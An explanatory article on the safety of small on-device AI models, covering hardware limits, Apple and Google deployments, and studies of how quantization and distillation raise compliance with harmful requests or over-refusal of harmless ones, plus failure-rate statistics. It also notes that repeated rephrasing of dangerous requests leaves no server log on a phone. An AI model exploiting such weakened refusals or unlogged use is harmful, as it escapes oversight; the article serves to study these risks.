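# The safety of small on-device AI models with known failure rates

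## What on-device models are and what is lost without a server

An on-device model is an AI model that runs on the user's own phone, watch, sensor, vehicle or robot instead of on a server. Chatbots usually send the user's question over the internet to a data center, where a very large model computes a reply and sends it back. With an on-device model, the question does not have to leave the device. Phone makers use these models to summarize messages, correct grammar, transcribe speech and describe pictures for people who cannot see them. Robot makers use related models to turn camera images and instructions into movements. The hardware is modest, so the models are small, and small models generally fail more often than the largest ones. (A failure is an output or action that does not meet the stated requirement, whether or not it harms anyone.) Makers can partly measure the failure rate before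 release, but they release the models anyway because they are private, quick to respond, cheap to run and available without a connection.

Most of the models discussed here are language models. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its reply one token at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model. For every new token, the chip must fetch the parameters in use from memory and calculate with them, so their number largely determines how much memory the model needs, how quickly it replies and how much power it draws. A model that uses up to about 4 billion parameters at a time counts as small.

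Reddi, in *Generative AI at the Edge*, credits two techniques with making small models surprisingly capable. Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits to save memory; a parameter cut from 16 bits to 4 has only 16 possible levels. Apple (2025) used both on the previous generation of its phone model, which had about 3 billion parameters. Cutting the parameters to 2 bits, or four levels, slightly lowered the model's score on a math test and slightly raised it on a knowledge test. Such coarse rounding works better if the model is trained for it. Google simulates the rounding during training so that the parameters adjust to it (Lacombe and Sanseviero, 2026, *Gemma 4 QAT models*). Once quantized, Google's smallest Gemma 4 model fits in 1 GB.

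Many products add a guard model, a second model that checks the main model's input, output or proposed actions and can block them. On a phone, the guard uses memory, battery and processing power that the main model also needs.

### Memory, speed, heat and battery

The memory a model's parameters need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Three billion parameters need 6 GB at 16 bits each and 0.75 GB at 2 bits. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, Google lists 26.7 GB, 13.4 GB and 6.7 GB at successively lower precision. These figures cover only the parameters, and the text in the conversation takes up more memory as it grows. A recent high-end phone has perhaps 8 to 12 GB in total, which the model must share with the operating system and any open apps. Reddi puts the memory of a microcontroller, the kind of chip found in a simple sensor, at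 a few megabytes. That is enough for a network that detects a spoken keyword, but hundreds of times too little for even the 1 GB Gemma.

Waiting time varies just as widely. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports speeds for one 2.7-billion-parameter model on several chips, and the mid-range phone chip was almost five times slower than the best one. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters at 4 bits each, in which each device wrote the same long essay twenty times with one-second pauses. The last column below shows how long a 300-token reply, a couple of hundred words, would take at the measured speed, excluding the time needed to process the question.

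| Device | Model | Tokens per second | Time to write 300 tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro, at its peak | 1.5 billion, 4-bit | 40.5 | 7 s | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| iPhone 16 Pro, hot | 1.5 billion, 4-bit | 23.7 | 13 s | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra, warmed up | 1.5 billion, 4-bit | 10.4 | 29 s | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Raspberry Pi 5 (a hobbyist computer) with an AI accelerator | 1.5 billion, 4-bit | 6.9 | 43 s | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
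| Top-range phone chip (Snapdragon 8 Elite) | 2.7 billion, 8-bit | 21.0 | 14 s | *From Data to Device* |
| Mid-range phone chip (Snapdragon 7s Gen 3) | 2.7 billion, 8-bit | 4.4 | 68 s | *From Data to Device* |

Heat explains the difference between the two iPhone rows. A phone typically has no fan, so its software slows the chip down when the case gets warm. By the last four essays, the iPhone had lost 41.5 percent of its peak speed. The Raspberry Pi, which drew under 2 watts, never slowed. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested one unit of each device, with different software on each, so the slowdown within a phone is firmer evidence than the differences in speed between phones.

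Running a device at full speed is also a poor strategy. In *EnerInfer* (2026), a device generating text continuously at full clock speed hit its temperature limit after 40 seconds and 690 tokens. At a lower, energy-saving clock speed, it lasted 165 seconds and produced 1,784 tokens. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) suggests that assistants switch to a smaller model or shorten their replies when the phone gets hot. That would save battery power, but the assistant's failure rate would then depend on the phone's temperature, and a test in a cool laboratory would miss this.

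Occasional use drains little of a phone's battery. The twenty essays used 5 percent of the iPhone's charge. AI Engineer, a conference series, summarizes a 2026 talk on Gemini Nano, Google's on-device model for Android, in which the speaker considered 10 to 20 uses a day no concern but warned that continuous use can drain a battery quickly. Some safeguards require continuous use, such as a guard model that checks every incoming message.

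### Apple's two models of 2026

Apple announced its third generation of foundation models, built in collaboration with Google, in June 2026. Two of the five models run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and is dense, meaning it uses all of them for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion and uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time. It handles images and sound as well as text, and Siri's new voices and dictation depend on it. Not every device that runs Apple's AI features can run Core Advanced; MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* mentions phones with 12 GB of memory.

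Even at 2 bits each, 20 billion parameters take up 5 GB, a large share of such a phone's memory. Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash storage, the slower and roomier memory that holds photos and apps, and copies across only the parts a request needs. Large server models often use a fraction of their parameters at a time too. Their designers divide most of the parameters into blocks called experts, and the model switches experts at every token. Flash is too slow for that, so Apple's model chooses its experts once per request and revises the choice only now and then:

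1. The feature that calls the model determines how many parameters will be active. Apple fixes this number in advance for each use, and it tested dictation and the new voices at 1 billion.
2. A small dense block processes the prompt and selects a set of experts to suit it.
3. The device copies the selected experts from flash into working memory, where they join a large group of shared experts that are active for every request.
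4. The shared and selected experts together form what amounts to an ordinary small dense model, which begins the reply.
5. At intervals during the reply the model selects again, and the device swaps experts where the choice has changed.

The method builds on work by Apple researchers. Pruning normally removes a model's least useful parameters permanently. In *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained the language model together with a predictor that selects which parameters to keep for each task, based on the user's instruction.

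Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, measured Apple's model on a MacBook Pro without opening any model file. The model picked new experts about every 32 tokens. Its file in flash was 4.95 GB, or about 2 bits per parameter. Just after a long request, the model and its guard models together held 2.0 GiB of working memory, compared with about 15 GiB for a comparable open model built the usual way. The chip drew about 4 watts. Apple's model was weakest at math, finishing last of the four models Simon compared. In its developer guide, Apple advises against using the model for basic math, code or logical reasoning.

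This design complicates testing because a tester who sends requests to the 20-billion-parameter model is testing many different small models, each assembled when a request arrives. A good result on one kind of request may not carry over to another.

### Other systems in use

The Android counterpart is Gemini Nano. Apps share a single copy of the model, which they reach through a system service called AICore. Google (2026) reported that over 140 million devices had Gemini Nano in April. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* listed the second version on the Pixel 9, the third on the Pixel 10, and one or the other on dozens of phones from other makers. The newest version is Gemini Nano 4, which Google built on Gemma 4 and describes as up to four times faster than its predecessor. In *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?*, Keverenge (2026) counted seven phones that supported it in August: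 four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung foldables. 石井 (2026) reported in *Pixel 11「Gemini Nano 4（プレビュー）」ついに展開* that it reached the Pixel 11 only in November, as a preview for developers. Most Android phones with an on-device language model therefore still run an older one.

Anyone can download Gemma 4. Google's *Gemma 4* presents the two smallest versions, E2B and E4B, as models for phones and small connected devices; the names refer to the "effective" 2 and 4 billion parameters in use. *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter version has been available since June for laptops with at least 16 GB of memory. A developer who builds directly on Gemma decides which safeguards to put around it. Macs now come with Apple's model built in, and any script can call it.

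Robots and vehicles have another reason to compute locally, since a moving machine cannot safely wait for a distant server or rely on network coverage. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, for example, runs on the robot itself.

### The exchange

Google tells app developers that on-device models keep data on the device, work without a reliable connection, and add nothing to the server bill. To protect privacy, AICore isolates each request, has no direct internet access, and keeps no record of inputs or outputs, according to Google's documentation. Running on the device also avoids the round trip to a data center, which matters for a suggested reply or a robot's next movement, but a mid-range phone that needs over a minute for a long answer loses far more time than it saves.

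With AICore, the maker gives up the server log, a record of requests and answers that a company can keep when it runs a model on its own computers. If users complain that a model invents medicine doses, staff with a log can search it, count the cases, work out a failure rate from real use, and rerun the same requests on a corrected model.

Correcting a model also takes longer. A company can replace a model on a server once, and every later request goes to the new version. The maker of an on-device model has to get the new version onto every device that runs it. AICore distributes updates on Android, but a phone that has been switched off for a month still has last month's model, and some hardware cannot run the newest version.

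Guard models also have to be smaller on a device than on a server. A server operator can put a guard of almost any size in front of the main model if it pays for the computing. On the Mac that Simon examined, the two guard models had only 300 million parameters each, but the process running them accounted for 0.7 of the 2.0 GiB of memory in use.

Misuse is also harder to detect and stop without a server. If someone tries two hundred phrasings of a request for dangerous instructions, the attempts leave a pattern in a server log, and the company can suspend the account. On a phone, each attempt disappears once the model has answered, and there may be no account to suspend. Google caps how many requests an app can make and how much battery it can use, and it blocks apps from calling the model in the background. But those limits only restrict volume, and a patient user can stay under them.

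Only some of these losses come from the hardware. The lack of logs is a choice in favor of privacy, since a phone could send failure reports to its maker if the owner agreed. A server does not guarantee logs either, as Apple promises that Private Cloud Compute, its server system for larger models, never stores user data. Small guards and slow updates are much harder to avoid. A hand-off, which passes a request the device cannot handle reliably to a larger model on a server or to a person, recovers some of what is lost. Handing off to a server requires a connection, however, and on Apple's system the app has to choose the server model itself.

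The maker of an on-device model has to find out before release much of what a server operator could learn afterward. So it matters how often these models fail, how much failure is tolerable for a given use, and who would notice if the true failure rate were higher than the tests suggested.

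## How shrinking a model changes its failures

Developers usually fit a language model onto a phone by combining a low parameter count with quantization and distillation. These three changes cause different failures, though people tend to blame them all on the model's size. A model with few parameters stores fewer facts. Quantization, which rounds the parameters, mostly changes answers that were only slightly more probable than an alternative. Distillation, which trains the model to imitate another one, can weaken behavior it learned earlier, as any further training can.

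Researchers have studied refusal more closely than any other behavior. Developers train chat models to decline requests for dangerous help, and a model can fail by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one.

### Missing facts

A language model stores facts in its parameters, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates of roughly 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. By those estimates, a 3-billion-parameter model can hold about 0.75 to 1.35 GB of facts, however long its makers train it.

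Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested how many of 2,150 Wikipedia facts each of 13 models had stored. They gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, so that it had every chance to complete the sentence. The models included four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and larger models had generally stored more of the facts. The strongest server models had stored 95 to 98 percent but could not recall 25 to 33 percent directly. Working through intermediate steps recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. A phone can use the same technique, though it takes more time and battery power, but it does little for facts the model never stored.

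Shrinking a model reduces its accuracy most on rare topics. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), models recalled scholarly references better when they were larger and when the topic appeared more often in their training data. The smallest models invented references that followed a template. If the same holds for medicines, a small model may describe a common painkiller correctly but invent the dose of a rare drug. An app can reduce such failures by adding a relevant document to the request or handing the question off.

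### Rounding four weights by hand

Quantization replaces each parameter, or weight, with the nearest point on a coarse grid. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, give the usual formula:

q = clip(round(w / s) + z)

Here w is the original weight and q is the integer the device stores. The scale factor s is the distance between grid points, z shifts the grid, and "clip" limits the result to the allowed range, for example −8 to 7 at 4 bits.

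For the weights 0.70, −0.34, 0.11 and −0.14 and an unshifted grid (z = 0), a scale of 0.10 puts the largest weight exactly on 7. The device stores the four integers and the scale, and multiplies each integer by the scale when it needs the weights.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.34 | −3.4 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.04 |
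| 0.11 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| −0.14 | −1.4 | −1 | −0.10 | +0.04 |

Real formats share one scale among a larger group of weights. The main format in Kaya (2026), *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, uses groups of 64, and storing the shared values raises the total to 4.5 bits per weight. One large weight can make rounding less accurate for the rest of its group. If the group above also contained a weight of 2.10, the scale would have to be 0.30, and both 0.11 and −0.14 would round to zero.

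Now suppose that these four weights decide whether the model refuses. (In a real model, the decision depends on far more.) The model multiplies each weight by a number computed from the request, adds up the results, and refuses if the total is below zero. For a request that produces the numbers 1, 2, 1 and 1, the totals are:

- Original: 0.70 − 0.68 + 0.11 − 0.14 = −0.01, so the model refuses.
- Rounded: 0.70 − 0.60 + 0.10 − 0.10 = +0.10, so the model answers.

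Most requests are not this close to the point where the model switches between answering and refusing. With the numbers 2, 1, 1 and 1, shrinking the model moves the total from 1.03 to 1.10, and it answers either way. With −1, −2, −1 and −1, the total falls from +0.01 to −0.10, and a model that used to answer now refuses. If one of these reversals introduces a mistake and another corrects one, the average score does not change.

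*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) found that shrinking a reward model, which scores competing answers and picks the better one, changed which choices it got wrong but barely changed its accuracy. Rounding the 1-billion-parameter model to 4 bits changed 119 of its 2,985 choices. Sixty became wrong and 59 became right, so accuracy moved from 88.41 to 88.38 percent.

One analysis treats the rounding error as random noise on the model's margin, the gap between its scores for two answers. If m is the original margin and σ is the typical shift from rounding, the chance that rounding reverses the model's choice is about Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. That gives 50 percent for a margin of zero, 16 percent for one σ and about 2 percent for two. Reversals were somewhat rarer than the formula predicts in all 30 combinations of reward model and rounding method,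 but 89 to 100 percent of them occurred at margins within two σ. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports a similar concentration. In one model, the 16.3 percent of questions where the original was least sure of its answer accounted for 86 to 100 percent of the answers that changed.

Rounding reverses more choices in smaller models because more of their choices are close. Within one family of reward models, the share of choices within two σ fell from 24.9 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0 percent at 8 billion, and the share that rounding reversed fell from 6.8 to 1.2 percent. The reversals do not always cancel out. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 133 choices became wrong and only 71 became right, which lowered accuracy by two percentage points. These results come from reward models rather than chatbots, but a chatbot also chooses among scored options each time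 it picks a token.

### Refusals after rounding

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests eight models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 520 harmful requests, running each model at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Two people labeled a sample of the answers, and the researchers used those labels to correct the automatic scoring. On average, the models complied with 28.0 percent of the requests at 16 bits, slightly fewer at 8 bits, and 30.6 percent at 4 bits.

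The effect of rounding to 4 bits varied widely between models. By the automatic count, one model failed to refuse 18.5 percentage points more often, while another failed 1.2 points less often. On 250 harmless requests, the average refusal rate rose only from 18.6 to 19.1 percent, but the rate for Qwen2.5-0.5B rose by 22.4 points and the rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from the same family, fell by 15.2 points.

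Kaya found the same unpredictability in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of 400 harmful requests. Its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8 percent, but it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests with similar wording. In one of two test settings, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift, and neither did any of the 8-bit copies.

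To find out why the directions differed, Kaya replaced the real rounding errors with random errors of the same size, which had almost no effect on average. Halving the real errors in Llama-3.2-3B still cut compliance by 5.8 points, although a standard check of text quality would probably have missed the change. So the shift depends on the exact pattern of errors, and each conversion tool produces its own pattern. A widely used 4-bit format from another tool did not shift compliance in either Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B.

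Some conversions do far more damage. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and precision. In ten of them, text quality fell little or not at all while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B. When Abbas and colleagues tested the same model with a different 4-bit method and requests from the same published collection, its refusal rate changed by only 0.4 points. The number of bits alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a 4-bit model still refuses harmful requests.

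A model's refusals need to be checked separately from its test scores on ordinary work. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on medical exam questions better than the other models when quantized to 4 bits, but its refusal rate for unethical medical requests fell from 37.3 to 30.7 percent.

### Training that anticipates rounding

All of these copies were made by rounding a finished model, which takes a single command. For Gemma 4, Google instead uses a method that rounds the weights during training. The model computes its answers with the rounded weights, while the training program keeps precise copies and adjusts those. In the worked example, the program might correct for the wrong answer by changing −0.34 to −0.36, which rounds to −0.40. The total for the borderline request would then be −0.10, and the rounded model would refuse again.

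Training that anticipates rounding preserves only the behavior its examples reward. In *Q-resafe*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made 4-bit copies of a version of Llama-2-7B that complied with 0.3 percent of harmful requests. They used three methods that also tune the model, and tuned it only on harmless conversations. After ordinary rounding with some tuning, the model complied with 18.5 percent of harmful requests. Training all the weights with rounding in mind gave 16.9 percent. A third method, which saves resources by training only a small set of added weights, gave 42.3 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that anticipating the rounding generally preserves more refusals, but in these results the choice of training method made a larger difference.

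The number of bits made little difference. At 8 bits, the same three methods gave 17.1, 15.1 and 41.7 percent. Since doubling the precision recovered less than two points, the tuning probably caused most of the loss. The comparison does not include a full-precision model tuned on the same conversations, which would have settled the question.

### Imitating a larger model

Distillation is also a form of further training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) isolates its effect in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters that their makers had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Each model learned to imitate a 7- to 9-billion-parameter model from its own family on about 15,000 harmless instructions. The small models kept the same number of parameters, and the experiment did not compare precisions,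 so neither size nor precision can explain the changes in their behavior.

On the test set where each model's compliance with harmful requests rose most, it went from 12.2 to 39.8 percent for Llama, from 16.0 to 51.4 percent for Gemma and from 17.7 to 30.8 percent for Qwen. On two easier sets, it rose by between 1.5 and 8 points. The size of the increase depended heavily on the layout of the training text. Without the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, Gemma reached only 19.2 percent and Qwen barely changed, at 17.8, though Llama still rose to 29.8. Training without the markers also improved the models' instruction following less.

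A few thousand rounds of training on harmless instructions were enough to make Gemma and Qwen less safe, even without a larger model to copy. When Budathoki and colleagues trained the small models this way, on the same instructions they had used for distillation, Gemma complied with 53.2 percent of the harmful requests and Qwen with 31.9 percent, about as many as after distillation. Only Llama did clearly worse with distillation, complying with 39.8 percent of the requests, compared with 22.5 percent without it.

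A student model distilled from a safe teacher can still be unsafe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that students trained on a safer model's refusals became less safe. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work in which students picked up a teacher's hidden traits from unrelated text. But students do not always inherit a teacher's traits. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students did not become overcautious.

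### Restoring refusals after quantization

A maker who still has the original model can use it to repair the rounded copy. In the second half of the ICML paper, Chen and colleagues send the same prompts to both models, label the original's answers as the better ones, and train the rounded copy to prefer them. To limit side effects, they change only the weights that most influence those answers, and they store the changes at the same low precision.

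The repair cut the 4-bit Llama-2-7B's compliance with harmful requests from 42.2 to 1.8 percent after 1.2 hours on a graphics processor, and the model's score on a general conversation test went up slightly. That run updated the most influential 60 percent of the weights. Updating only 20 percent left compliance at 13.9 percent.

Selecting weights mainly saves time. In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a rounded copy toward preferred answers in the ordinary way, without selecting weights. This reached the same 2.4 percent as their own method but took 3.8 hours instead of 1.2. Either training time is trivial for a maker about to ship a model to millions of phones.

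At 2 bits, the precision Apple uses, the repaired model still complied with 12.4 percent of harmful requests, compared with 37 to 82 percent for the unrepaired versions. The result is a reason for concern about 2-bit storage, but not an estimate for iPhones, because Apple's model is different and was trained separately. A repaired model also needs to be tested on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful ones.

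### Broken tool calls

Ordinary tasks fail less dramatically. To set a reminder or edit a note, an assistant must write a tool call, a structured message that specifies which function an app should run and its arguments, such as a date or a title. If one bracket is missing, the app may be unable to read the message.

A developer tested this on a Pixel 10a phone with Gemma 4 E2B and posted the results on Google's developer forum as *Gemma 4 E2B + LiteRT-LM 0.10.x on Mali GPU*. The test had 357 single requests in five styles of wording. Fourteen dummy tools, built to need different numbers of arguments, gave these results:

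| Arguments in the tool call | Calls that passed |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | 87–100% |
| 2 | 78–88% |
| 3, all text | 43–67% |
| 4, all text | 0% |

Splitting one four-argument tool into four tools with two arguments each raised the score in that category from 0 to 47 percent, without any change to the model. The developer attributes the earlier failures to the model reaching its output limit before it finished a long call.

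How the test defined a pass mattered almost as much. In the note-editing category, 87 percent of requests passed when the test checked only whether the model had called the right tool, but 47 percent passed when it checked whether the right note now contained the right text. Across the whole test, 71.4 percent passed the stricter check.

A software bug caused some of the failures in the table, so the results don't only reflect what 2 billion active parameters can do. The model turned "2026" into "202026" and "1029.3" into "1.0,293" on the phone's graphics processor, but not on its ordinary processor. The developer did not run a larger model or an unrounded copy for comparison, so the test cannot separate the effects of size and precision from each other or from the bug. It also covers only one phone, with about 25 requests per category. The drop from nearly 100 percent to zero is still far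 too large to be chance, and an app developer can act on it by keeping tool calls short.

### Whether smaller models are less safe

The best support for the common claim that small models are less safe comes from Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MOMAT*. They compared two sizes of Llama 2, a model family from 2023, before and after rounding the weights to 4 bits. The larger model was safer to begin with, and rounding did not make it less safe. On two sets of harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter model's compliance rose from 28.1 to 32.5 percent and from 25.0 to 28.0 percent, while the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 9.0 to 8.3 percent and from 21.0 to 19.0 percent.

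That pattern fits the finding that small models have more close calls. But the pattern comes from one pair of models, both too large for most phones, and Li and colleagues do not state how many requests they used, so changes of 2 to 4 points could be due to chance. The starting rates also depend heavily on the set-up, so only changes within one study are safe to compare. Chen and colleagues measured 0.3 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at full precision, on requests from the same collection that gave 28.1 percent here.

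The link between model size and failures largely disappears across model families. Huang and colleagues sent ten harmful requests to each of six models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, and counted any response other than a clear refusal as a failure.

| Model | Parameters in use | Refused at full precision | Refused at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
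| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | not tested | 8 of 10 |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 3 billion | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 billion | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 billion | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The largest model refused the fewest requests, and the smallest refused all ten. With only ten requests, one answer changes the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, so the small differences in the table aren't meaningful, including every change between full precision and 4 bits. But the gap between two refusals and ten is too wide to dismiss. Huang and colleagues partly blame quantization for the weakness of Phi-3.5-mini, but that model refused only two requests even at full precision, so its training is a likelier cause. It also scored highest of the six on a test of general knowledge, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked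 the model that refused least.

Refusal rates vary similarly for medical requests. The five models in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* refused between 10.2 and 74.9 percent of these requests at full precision. This range was wider than any change that rounding caused. Size affects safety because a smaller model knows less and rounding reverses more of its decisions, but a maker's training choices can outweigh both effects. A buyer therefore cannot infer a refusal rate from the number of parameters or bits. A maker has to test both harmful and harmless requests on the exact file it will ship.

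## How a failure rate is measured

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. Anyone who measures one must choose which cases to run, which unit to count (requests, tasks or hours), and which person or program decides whether an output is a failure. Changing any of these choices can change the rate, even if the model stays the same.

A model's measured failure rate can vary widely with the choice of test questions. Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026), in *Nexus*, gave four standard tests to a 0.8-billion-parameter model running on a phone. It failed 43 percent of the science questions, 60 percent of the general exam questions, 68 percent of the school math problems and 75 percent of the programming tasks. On another 24 questions with easily checked answers, it failed 8 percent. The combined rate for the four tests, 61 percent, depends on how many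 questions of each kind the researchers included.

A low rate per request can also hide a high rate per task. If a model gets 1 percent of requests wrong, and a task takes 20 requests that must all succeed, the task fails about 18 percent of the time. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), give the general conversion:

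P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance of failure per request, n is the number of requests, and P is the chance of at least one failure. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a one-in-a-million chance of failure per decision gives about a 3.5 percent chance of at least one failure in an hour. The formula assumes that p stays constant and that nothing catches a mistake before it matters.

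The scoring rule can affect a measured failure rate as much as the model does. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (Michelson, Muric and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions and scored the answers in two ways. The strict rule accepted only a single letter, while the permissive rule searched the model's text for one. The smallest model, with 135 million parameters, failed 95 percent of the questions under the strict rule and 86.5 percent under the permissive one. After quantization to 4 bits, it failed 100 and 87.5 percent, an increase of five percentage points under the strict rule but only one under the permissive rule. Random guessing would fail 85.7 percent of the time, so even the permissive scores are no evidence of skill.

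Free-form answers are harder to score, and people cannot read millions of them, so testers often use another language model as the judge. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) relates the rate such a judge reports to the true one:

judged rate = F + (T − F) × true rate

T is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and F is the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are failures, T is 90 percent and F is 5 percent. The judge flags 18 of the failures and 49 of the 980 good answers, so the measured failure rate is 6.7 percent, while the true rate is 2 percent.

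A tester who knows T and F can calculate the true failure rate from the judge's scores. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), experts and the judge both score a small sample to measure the judge's error rates, and the judge alone scores a much larger one. When failures are rare, a small error in F changes the result a lot. The same 6.7 percent would mean a true rate of 3.1 percent if F were 4 percent, but 0.8 percent if F were 6 percent. People would have to label about 1,800 good answers to estimate F to within one percentage point.

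### What a test without failures proves

A model that handles ten requests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 26 percent. If each request fails independently with probability p, the chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 5 percent when p is 26 percent and smaller when p is higher. Statisticians call 26 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. A tester who always calculates the bound this way will set it below the true rate at most 5 percent of the time.

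For larger tests there is a shortcut, the rule of three:

1. The upper bound is the value of p at which n successes in a row have a 5 percent chance: (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

With ten trials the shortcut gives 30 percent instead of 26, but above about 30 trials it is close enough for most purposes. Even a few failures raise the bound considerably:

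| Trials | Upper bound after no failures | After 1 failure | After 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.77% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% | 0.078% |

A model that refuses ten out of ten harmful requests, for example, might still comply with a quarter of such requests.

Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. For a language model, the subgroups might be languages. If a model handles 3,000 requests without a failure, but only 30 of them are in Welsh, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent overall and about 10 percent for Welsh.

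### Very rare failures

The rule of three also applies to hours of operation. To show with 95 percent confidence that a machine fails less than once per million hours, a tester needs about 3 million hours without a failure. Running around the clock, one machine would take 342 years to reach that total, and a thousand machines would take 125 days. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours.

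Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures, so even with 10,000 copies under test, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear. They also considered fixing bugs as testing reveals them and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. On that trend, reaching the target would take 23 fixes, and finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years.

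*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same kind of calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a car is at least that safe, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. At 50 percent confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 0.7, and the required distance falls in proportion.

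Estimating a failure rate takes far more data than setting an upper bound on it. To measure any rare failure rate to within a fifth of its value, a tester has to observe about 96 failures. That takes 8.8 billion miles of driving for traffic deaths at the rate of human drivers, but only 9,600 requests for an assistant that fails on 1 percent of them.

Phone assistants are easier to test because a tester can send requests much faster than users would. A hundred phones that each answer a request every ten seconds would answer 3 million in three and a half days. If none of those answers were failures, that would be enough to show a failure rate below one per million requests. Checking the answers is harder. A person who checks one a minute would need 50,000 hours, and a judge model that wrongly flags 5 percent of good answers would flag 150,000 of them.

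A robot that acts many times a second has no such advantage, because its failure limit is set per hour and much of its testing has to happen in real time. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest." Testing a robot's model can therefore support a claim about common failures, but the claim that the robot will almost never injure anyone has to rest partly on other safeguards, such as a separate limit on its force.

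### Testing the model as it runs on the device

Testing a phone model on a server is faster than testing it on a phone. To find out whether the results carry over, Shekar and colleagues ran the same 8-bit file on a POCO F6 phone and on a server, using the same 180 questions. The model always chose its most probable next token, so there was no random sampling. The phone and the server agreed on pass or fail for 171 questions, or 95 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 91 to 97 percent). The phone answered 70 questions correctly and the server 73. Of the nine questions on which they disagreed, the server got six right and the phone three. Shekar and colleagues explain that the two processors do the same arithmetic in a different order, which causes tiny rounding differences that can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally probable.

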